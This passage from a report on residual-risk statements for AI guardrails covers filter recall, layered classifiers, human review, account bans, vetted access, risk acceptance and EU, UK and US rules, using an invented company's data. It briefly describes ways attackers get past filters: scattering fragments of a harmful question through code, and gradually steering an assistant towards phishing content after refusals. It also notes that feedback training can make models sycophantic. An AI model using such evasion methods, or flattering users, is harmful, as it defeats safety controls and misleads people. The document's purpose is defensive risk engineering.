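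Software engineers met this problem much earlier. They hoped that programs written separately to the same specification would fail independently, but Knight and Leveson showed that they didn't. AI-written programs seem to have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts. Diversity did help, but a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the expected gain in reliability.

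Reliability engineers often account for shared failures with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. If 10% of the guardrail's fraud misses had a cause that also made the new filter fail, 145 messages a month would get through even if the filter caught everything else.

The best second layer may therefore not be the one with the highest recall. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that ten AI safety techniques that always fail together protect no better than one, and that a weaker technique can be worth more if it fails on different cases. A filter with 40% recall on all fraud but 35% on the fraud the guardrail misses would leave about 940 messages, compared with 1,160 for the filter with 60% recall.

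Measuring conditional recall takes little work once a team has a collection of misses. The company can run the new filter on the 87 fraud cases that the guardrail missed. If the filter catches 17, conditional recall is about 20%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 29%, and about 1,030 to 1,270 messages a month would still get past both layers. The self-harm test has only 28 misses, so the interval would be wider. The biological-weapons test has none, so the company would have to find or write cases that defeat the guardrail before it could claim any figure for a second layer.

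The assistant's own refusals are a layer too. If the company has already counted them in the chance that a miss leads to harm, it shouldn't subtract them again here.

### Filters that decide what other filters see

A second layer can also lower total recall, depending on how the company connects it. Suppose a lightweight screen checks every message and forwards only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, and only the classifier can block messages. If the screen forwards 90% of fraud and the classifier catches 80% of the fraud it receives, total recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Even a perfect classifier couldn't raise total recall above 90%, because it never receives the other 10% of fraud.

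Anthropic's two-stage constitutional classifier uses this kind of arrangement. It saves computing and reduces false alarms, since both stages must flag a harmless message before the system blocks it. When either of two filters can block a message, false alarms add up. Two filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless messages will together block between 2% and 4%, which is up to 400,000 of the company's messages a month. The statement should therefore specify which messages each layer checks, and which layers can block, before it gives a combined figure.

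### Is it worth putting numbers on this?

The calculation above is a small version of probabilistic risk assessment, which traces sequences of events from a hazard to a harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme and is now standard in nuclear power. Quantifying risk also lets regulators set numerical limits on it. American aviation regulators, for example, require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

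The main argument for doing this with AI is that other people can check a number. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, whereas a predicted tenfold rise that never appears in loss statistics is a reason to revise the model. A reviewer can also dispute one factor without rejecting the whole estimate. In a small trial, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. One reviewer doesn't prove much, but these estimates weren't so arbitrary that he would have accepted any number.

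The objection to these estimates is that they look more exact than they are. Nuclear engineers can combine known failure rates for valves and pumps, but a language model doesn't divide into parts like that, and its attackers adapt. Wisakanto and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that nobody can properly validate estimates of events that have never happened and that people are poor at telling small probabilities apart.

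Research on cyber attacks supports the sceptics on exact figures. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks and asked nine experts to estimate one of them. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Language models made the estimates for the other eight. In a few scenarios, these estimates implied that AI lowered the risk, partly because their ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which reduced the mean. The company's fraud estimate is sensitive in the same way, since its mean is twice its median only because its ranges are wide. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

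Worst-case figures aren't always reliable either. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that when an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the helium release far exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

The objection is right about totals but weaker about comparisons. If the new filter stops 290 of the 1,450 missed fraud messages, and those 290 are typical of the misses, it cuts expected fraud losses by 20%. The chance of a loss and the average loss are guesses, but they cancel in this comparison. They don't cancel when the company compares fraud with biological weapons, so an exact-looking ranking of the two would be misleading. Even without an estimate, a risk owner who signs the statement has judged the harm to be small enough. Clymer and colleagues call their estimate of misuse risk a toy model with highly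 uncertain parameters, but still prefer it to no model.

### What to write when a factor is unknown

Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact figures with ordered bands. Their six severity levels run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and their nine likelihood levels run from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions for each level they choose. For example, if a red team bypassed a filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would consider how closely the test resembled real use, then count the result as partial evidence for one step of a scenario. When one part of a system has several scenarios, the summary reports the worst instead of an average.

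Tenfold bands suit severity and the chance of harm, where even the order of magnitude is uncertain, but they are too coarse for the number of misses. Raising fraud recall from 71% to 85% would roughly halve the number of missed messages, yet the band might not change.

If prevalence is unknown, the company can still report misses per 1,000 harmful messages, which is 290 for fraud, and let readers apply their own traffic estimate. An upper bound is also useful if the statement includes the assumption behind it. Combining several cautious bounds soon produces figures like the $340,000 above, and readers who see too many such figures will stop taking them seriously.

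When there is no basis even for a band, the entry should be "unknown", with a note on what evidence would allow an estimate. Many spreadsheets treat an empty cell as zero, so a blank would make the expected harm come out as zero.

| Hazard class (invented data) | Misses a month | Chance that a miss leads to harm | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | About 70 | Unknown; nobody has reviewed the assistant's replies to missed messages | Up to death | Not calculated |
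| Fraud | About 1,450; 600 to 3,400 with uncertain prevalence | 0.1% to 2%, mostly a guess | Average loss of $500 to $5,000, mostly a guess | $1,300 to $76,000 a month; mean about $21,000 |
| Biological weapons | At most about 0.1, if two requests arrive a month | Unknown | Possibly catastrophic | Not calculated; reported separately |

The self-harm gap is the easiest to narrow. The company can send the 28 missed test messages to the assistant and have a clinician read the replies to see whether the assistant typically encourages self-harm or refers the user to a crisis line.

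## What can be done about a hazard class the guardrail does not fully catch?

The invented company's guardrail misses 29% of fraud. The easiest remedy is usually to lower the threshold for fraud, because staff can do this in minutes and reverse it if complaints rise. If the lower threshold blocks too many honest customers, the company can improve the filter, add other controls behind it, restrict the product or accept the gap.

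### Lowering the threshold

Suppose the company measures its false-positive rate for fraud and finds it is 0.1%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises recall to 85% but also raises the false-positive rate to 0.6%.

| Fraud class, per month (invented data) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71% | 85% | +14 points |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.6% | +0.5 points |
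| Fraudulent messages caught | 3,550 | 4,250 | +700 |
| Harmless messages blocked | about 10,000 | about 60,000 | about +50,000 |

The lower threshold blocks roughly 71 more harmless messages for each extra catch. The average over all 4,250 catches is only 14, so a team that looks at the average will underestimate how many harmless messages the guardrail blocks to make the last 700 catches.

This change benefits potential victims of fraud, many of whom never use the assistant. It burdens honest users, and it hurts the company when they complain or leave. A company that listens only to its customers will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

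The extra false positives also affect some honest users much more than others. If 200,000 of the month's harmless messages are about invoices and payments, and all the extra false positives fall on them, the guardrail will block another quarter of those messages. A bookkeeper might then find the assistant useless, even though most users would notice no change.

The company's simulation put expected fraud losses at about $21,000 a month. Raising recall to 85% would remove 14 of every 29 misses and save about $10,000 a month, if the newly caught messages are typical of the misses. The saving is about 20 cents for each extra harmless message blocked. Spending half a minute rewording a blocked message costs about 17 cents at $20 an hour, so the change roughly breaks even. However, the saving per blocked message would be about 1 cent at the low end of the loss estimate and 73 cents at the high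 end, so the company can't tell from this calculation whether the change is worthwhile.

The right threshold may depend on what happens after a flag. A low threshold makes sense if a self-harm flag adds a helpline number to the assistant's normal answer, since a false positive does the user little harm, but the same threshold could do harm if the flag ends the conversation. For a catastrophic hazard, even thousands of false alarms per real case may be worth accepting.

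Some guardrails have no useful threshold to lower. Kang and colleagues note that many hosted guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't expose a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guardrail that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the guardrail kept about a tenth of its recall.

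If a guardrail outputs a score, its default threshold may be a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. A deployer shouldn't simply copy that threshold, because benchmark F1 understates the burden of false positives on real traffic.

### Improving the filter or adding a different one

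Retraining is a good option when the missed cases share a recognisable pattern. Fake invoices and false bank notices account for 51 of the company's 87 missed fraud cases. If new training examples raised recall on these two types from 43% to 80%, overall fraud recall would reach 82%, nearly as high as at the lower threshold. The company would have to confirm the improvement on new cases and retest its other hazard classes, since retraining can make a filter miss cases it used to catch.

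Another guardrail may already handle the class better. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the smaller Granite Guardian model caught 86% of harmful finance cases, compared with 61% for Llama Guard 4. Judging from its scores, Granite Guardian also flagged about 4% of the harmless finance cases, which closely resembled the harmful ones. A false-positive rate near 4% on all traffic would block about 400,000 of the company's messages a month, so such a model would work better as a specialist that checks only suspicious messages.

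Cunningham and colleagues use this arrangement in their two-stage weapons classifier. The first stage forwards about 10% of traffic to a model roughly three times its size. The first stage can use a low threshold because its flags lead to review by the larger model instead of a refusal.

The invented company could do the same for fraud. It would still block messages that score above 0.5 and send those between 0.3 and 0.5 to a stronger classifier. If that classifier catches 80% of the fraud it receives and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless messages, the company catches 560 more fraudulent messages and blocks 5,000 more harmless ones, which is about 9 harmless messages blocked per extra catch instead of 71.

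A stronger classifier still can't catch what the first filter scores below 0.3. For those cases the company needs a layer that fails on different inputs, preferably because it receives different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past an input filter by scattering pieces of a harmful question through a block of code. The attack often became visible when the main model put the pieces back together in its answer, so they switched to a classifier that reads the answer alongside the question. A second input filter from another vendor would still receive only the scattered pieces.

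### Testing a control on the missed cases

A compensating control can have an excellent record and still do nothing about the guardrail's misses. For example, 95% of the accounts the company suspends for fraud may belong to fraudsters, but if suspension depends on the guardrail's flags, a fraudster whose messages all pass will never lose an account. Similarly, human reviewers who see only messages that scored close to the threshold will not catch misses that scored far from it.

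The company should therefore measure each new control's conditional recall on the 87 fraud cases that its guardrail missed. To test a control that acts on accounts, the company has to build realistic account histories around those cases.

It should then test all the layers together, including on harmless messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stacked seven safeguards around small, older language models. Separate measurements of each safeguard implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One safeguard was good at telling ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones, yet it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised to get past it. The exact figures may not carry over to newer models, but the method does. It includes attacking the finished system as well as rerunning prompts that were previously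 missed.

### Sending borderline cases to people

Human review is suitable when the decision can wait and the reviewer can use context that the filter lacks. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends reserving human review for hard cases that involve values, cultural context or ambiguous intent. A request for a realistic phishing email "for staff training" is a good example of ambiguous intent.

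Volume is the main obstacle to human review. Each month, about 50,700 of the invented company's messages score between 0.3 and 0.5. At one minute per message, reviewing them would take 845 hours, which is the work of about six full-time staff. If the stronger classifier screened them first, reviewers would receive about 5,560 messages and need 93 hours.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' decisions with experts' labels in two policy areas. A majority vote of three trained reviewers had a higher F1 score than a single reviewer, by 3.4 points in one area and 2.7 in the other. The gain is modest for three times the work, so a company might use three reviewers only for severe hazard classes. These reviewers judged public posts, so their accuracy on private chats with an AI system could differ.

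A case in Canada shows how review can fail after the filter has worked. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the country's AI minister that an automated system had detected a ChatGPT user's account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but didn't contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

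The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* cites an earlier report that about a dozen employees debated the case and that some urged leaders to alert the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. Higher recall would not have changed the June decision, because the filter had already caught the account. A residual-risk statement that lists human review should therefore also record what reviewers can do and when they must do it.

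Loosening the criteria for referral can also harm people. OpenAI told The Straits Times that intervention can distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns (*OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*). In the same article, the lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police.

One case can't show how often reviewers get such decisions wrong. A company that relies on reviewers should check a sample of the cases they closed as well as those they escalated.

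### Acting on accounts

Account enforcement works best when a few people cause much of the harm, but it is weakest against the scams that the guardrail misses most. If the company suspends an account after five fraud flags in a month, a fraudster who sends ten messages, each with a 71% chance of detection, has about a 96% chance of suspension. If all ten are fake invoices or bank notices, which the guardrail catches only 43% of the time, the chance of suspension falls to 44%.

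Suspending accounts after five flags can also magnify false positives. A bookkeeper who sends 100 messages, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged as fraud, has a 56% chance of reaching five flags. Losing an account is much worse than having to reword a message, so the company should have a person check suspensions or offer a quick appeal.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. In the first half of 2026, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

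This could mean Anthropic made more mistakes, corrected them more readily, or received appeals from different people. The 2026 count also explicitly includes breaches of terms of service and regional restrictions, so it isn't a count of dangerous users. Neither set of figures shows how many abusive accounts Anthropic missed or how many banned people came back.

Banned users do come back. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, and although OpenAI had a system for detecting repeat violators, it discovered the account only after the police released the attacker's name. Criminals can also use someone else's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to target other organisations. Anthropic selected notable cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

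### Restricting the feature or the users

If one feature accounts for much of the harm, the company can limit that feature. For example, it could stop new accounts from generating formatted invoices with bank details. This reduces the number of dangerous requests the assistant can fulfil, whatever the guardrail's recall, but honest new customers also lose the feature.

Vetted access keeps a feature available to people with a good reason to use it. It suits hazards where the same request can be legitimate or dangerous depending on who sends it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests blocking requests for working software exploits from most users but allowing them from authenticated security researchers. It also recommends monitoring those researchers' use, in case someone steals their credentials.

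OpenAI introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later added tiers. Customers in the highest tiers get a model that refuses less security work. Individuals must pass a government ID check and further identity checks. Biometric Update reports that members who don't meet a new passkey requirement return to standard access. OpenAI also gave the model to American and British government institutes so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

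This is evidence that vetted access is feasible, but not that it reduces harm. A risk owner would want to know how many malicious applicants gain access and how many honest ones give up, but published data on either appear scarce.

Verified access is less developed in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological requests that models should refuse or permit, recommends refusing some content to almost everyone and opening other content to verified scientists with institutional oversight. It notes that nobody has systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists inconsistent customer checks by cloud providers and the lack of a binding verification regime as current gaps. Access checks also can't control who uses a model whose weights anyone can download.

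A residual-risk statement should give exempt traffic its own entry, mark it "not covered", and name any control that replaces the filter. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off for eleven months. They caught nothing in those chats, regardless of their recall on other traffic.

### Warning deployers, accepting the gap or withholding release

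A warning helps only if the recipient can act on it. If the invented company licensed its guardrail to a bank, it should tell the bank that the guardrail caught 43% of fake invoices and bank notices, and that nobody has tested it in Spanish. The bank could then require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's account details. A warning that "fraud detection may be imperfect" would be useless to the bank.

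Accepting the gap makes sense when the remaining harm is limited and the next remedy would cost more than it saves. The acceptance should include conditions that trigger a decision, because a plan to "continue to monitor" doesn't commit anyone to act. For example, the company might accept its current fraud recall for three months, then restrict invoice generation if losses exceed $50,000 or recall on invoices is still below 70%.

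Withholding release is appropriate when the model could contribute to catastrophic harm and there is no good evidence that the controls work. The company doesn't have to withhold the whole product if it can reliably remove the dangerous feature or limit it to vetted users.

### Choosing by severity, recall and reversibility

The table below is a proposed starting point. "High recall" means the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall is at least 90%. For catastrophic hazards, skilled attackers must also have tried for a substantial time to get past the controls and failed.

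| Severity | Can someone undo the harm? | High recall | Low or poorly known recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as insults | Mostly | Accept and review at the next version | Retrain when practical; warn deployers; accept for now |
| Minor, such as a leaked private detail | No | Accept with conditions | Lower the threshold or add a second classifier |
| Serious for individuals, such as fraud that a bank can refund | Mostly | Accept with conditions; act on repeat offenders | Add a tested second layer; act on accounts; accept only for a short, fixed period |
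| Serious for individuals, such as self-harm | No | Check the model's replies to missed cases before accepting | Restrict the feature or users until a tested control covers the gap |
| Catastrophic, such as biological weapons | No | Keep a dedicated classifier, vetted access and regular expert attacks; accept with strict expiry conditions | Remove the capability or withhold release |

The 90% cut-off is a judgement, and a company with huge traffic might need a higher one. In the invented data, self-harm only just qualifies as high recall, with an interval of about 90% to 95%, and fraud falls far short. Biological weapons meet the first condition, because 60 catches in 60 cases give an interval that starts at about 94%. They fail the second because nobody has tested the guardrail against determined attackers.

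### A severe class with too few examples

According to the table, the invented company should therefore remove its assistant's ability to help with biological weapons or withdraw the product. It should first have experts test whether the assistant can give meaningful help with the guardrail off. If it can't, the guardrail's recall matters much less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach at Google DeepMind, which introduces safeguards against severe misuse when tests find a dangerous capability.

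If the assistant can help, the company can't wait for more real cases. Shah and colleagues make this point about severe risks in general, because the evidence would be a disaster. They recommend giving red-teamers extra advantages to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. For example, the red-teamers might know exactly how the safeguards work, or face a filter with a looser threshold.

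A looser threshold also makes a small test more informative. If ten attacks on the normal filter all fail, the company learns little, but four of ten might succeed against a weakened filter. The company can then check whether the normal filter catches those four easily or only barely. Shah and colleagues also advise keeping red-teamers separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't both overlook the same weakness.

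The company can also block a broader class, such as detailed laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. That class has more examples, so the guardrail's recall on it is easier to measure. The broader block would also stop legitimate scientists, so vetted access becomes useful. High recall on the broader class still wouldn't prove high recall on weapons requests, since people trying to hide their purpose may word them differently.

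### Harm that appears only over many messages

Some harmful requests emerge gradually. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a company's travel assistant to write a hypothetical phishing email for security testing. After several refusals, the user steers the assistant step by step towards malicious content. The paper recommends looking for near-copies of refused requests and for sudden changes in what the user seems to want.

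These signals need testing like any other control, because honest people also reword requests that the guardrail wrongly refuses. Test cases should be whole conversations or account histories, with similar harmless ones for comparison. Recall is then the share of harmful conversations that the system stops. The statement should also record how early it stops them, because catching 70% of scams before the assistant starts writing the final letter is much more useful than catching 90% after it has finished.

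If the company keeps conversations for only a week, it can't detect a pattern that takes a month to develop. Longer storage might improve detection, but it would affect every user's privacy. Until the company has tested a method that covers the whole pattern, the hazard's status should be "not covered".

### A class whose definition is disputed

More test cases won't resolve a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Suppose the company adds 500 messages from people who are in distress but aren't asking for help hurting themselves, and the guardrail flags 150 of them. If "self-harm" covers only encouragement and assistance, recall is still 93% and those 150 flags are false positives. If the class includes any sign that a user is at risk, the guardrail has caught 522 of 900 cases, a recall of 58%.

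The company should report both figures until someone decides between the definitions. Better still, it can split the class. Requests for self-harm methods could be blocked, while signs of distress could lead to a supportive answer and a helpline. People who disagree about whether distress is "unsafe" may still agree on how the assistant should respond.

Definitions also change after incidents. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the police. A company that keeps its test cases and the reason for each label can recalculate recall under a new definition without starting again.

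## Who may accept the remaining risk, and what do laws and standards require?

If a test shows that a guardrail misses 29% of fraud, someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. That decision depends on how much harm people should have to bear and what they get in return. Safety engineers therefore treat risk acceptance as a task of its own. The Defence Safety Authority's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), British guidance on munitions and explosives, quotes a defence standard that lists risk estimation, risk evaluation, risk reduction and risk acceptance as separate tasks.

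Having testers decide whether a risk is acceptable can distort both the measurement and the decision. If the invented company's testers had to cancel a launch whenever fraud recall fell below 75%, they would have a reason to drop ambiguous cases that lowered the score. A manager who received only the word "pass" wouldn't know how much risk they had accepted. The testers should report 71%, with its interval and gaps, and leave the decision to the risk owner.

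The risk owner should also decide beforehand how much risk is too much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company with no explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise. If the tolerance is written down, people can also see when it is later weakened.

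The wording of the criterion can decide whether a risk is accepted. The company's simulation put expected fraud losses at about $21,000 a month, with roughly a one in ten chance that they exceed $50,000. The company could accept this risk under a limit of $25,000 on the mean, but not if it had to be 95% sure that losses were below $50,000. A risk owner who chose between these criteria after seeing the results could justify either decision. The company's fraud entry sets no limit on losses, so the decision on 1 October to accept the risk rested on one person's judgement.

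### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk below that limit. British safety regulation also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner may stop reducing risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed.

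The word "grossly" makes ALARP stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The stronger classifier considered earlier would catch 560 of the 1,450 missed fraud messages, saving about $8,100 a month if they are typical of the misses. It would also block 5,000 more harmless messages, costing users about $800. If the classifier costs $12,000 a month to run, the total cost is about 1.6 times the saving. An ordinary comparison would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it. At $200,000 a month, the total cost would be about 25 times the saving, and the company could reasonably refuse. British law sets no fixed ratio between these two at which refusal becomes reasonable.

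The saving could be anywhere from about $500 to $29,000 a month, so the $12,800 cost could be 25 times the saving or less than half of it. Under British health and safety law, the duty holder has to show that a further measure wasn't reasonably practicable, so a company that doesn't know how much a control would save is in a weak position to refuse it.

ALARP is harder to apply to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues say that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the risk infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this problem. But ALARP helps only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe, because no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss. British regulators also set an upper limit on risk, above which they normally won't allow an activity whatever its benefits. A developer of a model that can help with biological weapons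 needs such a limit too.

A control can also create new risks that someone has to accept. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback, which reduces harmful answers but can make the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. If the invented company lowers its fraud threshold, the risk owner should sign for the extra blocked invoices as well as the remaining fraud.

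### Accepting risk for other people

The head of consumer safety accepted a risk that falls mostly on people outside the company. The company didn't ask fraud victims whether they accepted the risk, and it keeps the subscription income while they lose money. This is a serious objection to letting a developer or deployer act as risk owner.

Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The company should estimate the risk because it knows the most about its filter, but that knowledge is a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk strangers should bear. A surgeon, for example, knows more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent.

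The invented company should decide only within limits set by others. Feakins and colleagues list developers, regulators and users among those who need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* also called for more stakeholder involvement and more guidance from regulators. Banks and fraud victims could tell the company that its loss estimate leaves out distress and the time people spend recovering their money. But consulting them has little effect if the company can ignore what they say.

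The company could also compensate victims, which would make it bear some of the cost of its own decision. This might work for fraud when someone can trace a letter to the assistant, but it can't work for a death or a pandemic.

Who may accept a risk should therefore depend on how severe and reversible the harm is. The company's head of consumer safety could reasonably accept fraud losses up to a limit the board set after hearing from banks and victims. For self-harm, a clinician and an executive with no responsibility for the product's revenue should also have to agree. No company should be able to decide alone to accept a known, substantial chance of helping with a biological attack, because almost everyone who might be harmed is outside the company.

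### What the main rules cover

The rules below apply to different parties, and some come closer than others to requiring a residual-risk statement. None clearly requires a miss rate for each hazard class.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Decision about remaining risk | Figures by hazard class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Medical-device makers that follow it, often to satisfy regulators | For each risk and overall | No set format; estimates may be qualitative |
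| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 13 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | For each hazard and overall | Test metrics and accuracy, but not expressly for each hazard |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that provide the most advanced general-purpose models | For each systemic risk and overall | Risk estimates for each systemic risk; filter recall not listed |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Remaining risks to be documented | No |
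| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Left largely to the developer's own framework | No |

Probably none of the binding rules would apply to the invented company if it runs a general chat assistant on another developer's model, but it could still borrow from those rules.

### Medical devices and the NIST framework

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, has the most complete procedure for accepting residual risk. The manufacturer writes its criteria for acceptable risk into a plan, applies controls and compares each remaining risk with the criteria. If a risk is still too high and further control isn't practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's medical benefits. The manufacturer then evaluates the overall residual risk and discloses significant residual risks to users in the accompanying documents.

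The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the word "significant" leaves the manufacturer some discretion over what to disclose. The standard also concerns harm to people rather than filter errors. If the company sold its assistant as a medical device for patients with depression, a 7% miss rate on self-harm would be only one input. The company would also have to evaluate the chance that a patient comes to harm after a miss, which its own table lists as unknown.

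NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Item MANAGE 1.4 calls for documenting negative residual risks both to organisations that acquire an AI system and to its end users. If a company licenses its guardrail to a bank, for example, the bank and its customers face different risks and need different information.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Taken literally, that would put fraud and biological weapons in one total and hide the differences between them. An organisation can avoid this by documenting each class of risk separately, but the framework doesn't require it.

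### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". This requirement is close to the purpose of a residual-risk statement, but the Act doesn't specify who makes the judgement or how much risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider makes the first judgement because it runs the risk management system.

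The Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the proposal's approach to acceptability unworkable and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. The final text instead requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through adequate design and development.

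On its own, that could be stricter than ALARP, because a classifier that costs $200,000 a month is still technically feasible. But Article 9 covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it calls for an appropriate balance between measures. These phrases will probably bring cost into the decision, though less explicitly than the British rule does.

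Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. For example, a provider could require the lower end of the 95% interval for recall to be at least 90%. The Act doesn't expressly require a separate threshold for each hazard, but a provider that measured only overall accuracy would struggle to explain how it had judged the residual risk of each one. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which is a good reason to measure a self-harm filter's recall on teenagers' messages.

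According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a provider's instructions to deployers must include the accuracy they can expect, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable uses and misuses that may create risks and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the aim of these duties, urges providers to give this information clearly and without misleading statements. If a provider knew its filter caught 43% of fake invoices but told a deployer only that it "blocks most scams", that claim would be hard to defend under this standard.

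Neither article applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI embedded in regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

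### The EU code of practice

Separate duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with those duties. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed it, and that the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's part on systemic risk.

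Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must write down in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this because companies can no longer decide at their own discretion around the time of release. However, companies still write the tiers themselves and could choose lenient ones.

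The acceptance decision must include a safety margin that allows for gaps in the tests, later gains in capability and the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards. The invented company's filter caught all 60 ordinary biological-weapons cases, but nobody has tried to evade it, so this result would give the company little basis for choosing a margin. If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again before proceeding.

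Signatories then explain the decision to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report, which shares several fields with a residual-risk statement:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- estimates of each systemic risk, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model tested at its full capability
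- the safeguards in use and their limitations
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators

The listed contents don't include recall for each filter, although a filter's limitations are hard to describe without it. The scope is also narrower than a residual-risk statement's, because ordinary fraud and most self-harm cases probably don't count as systemic risks. Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

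The code is unusually specific about who owns a risk. A signatory can meet its requirements by making the executives in charge of research or products responsible for managing the risks those activities create. Another executive, who is not responsible for those activities, monitors how the first group manages the risks. A board committee or independent body oversees the process, and an audit function checks it. At the invented company, the head of product would own the fraud risk and the head of consumer safety would monitor it, so the person who gains from a launch would have to answer for its harms and someone else could object.

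### State laws in the United States

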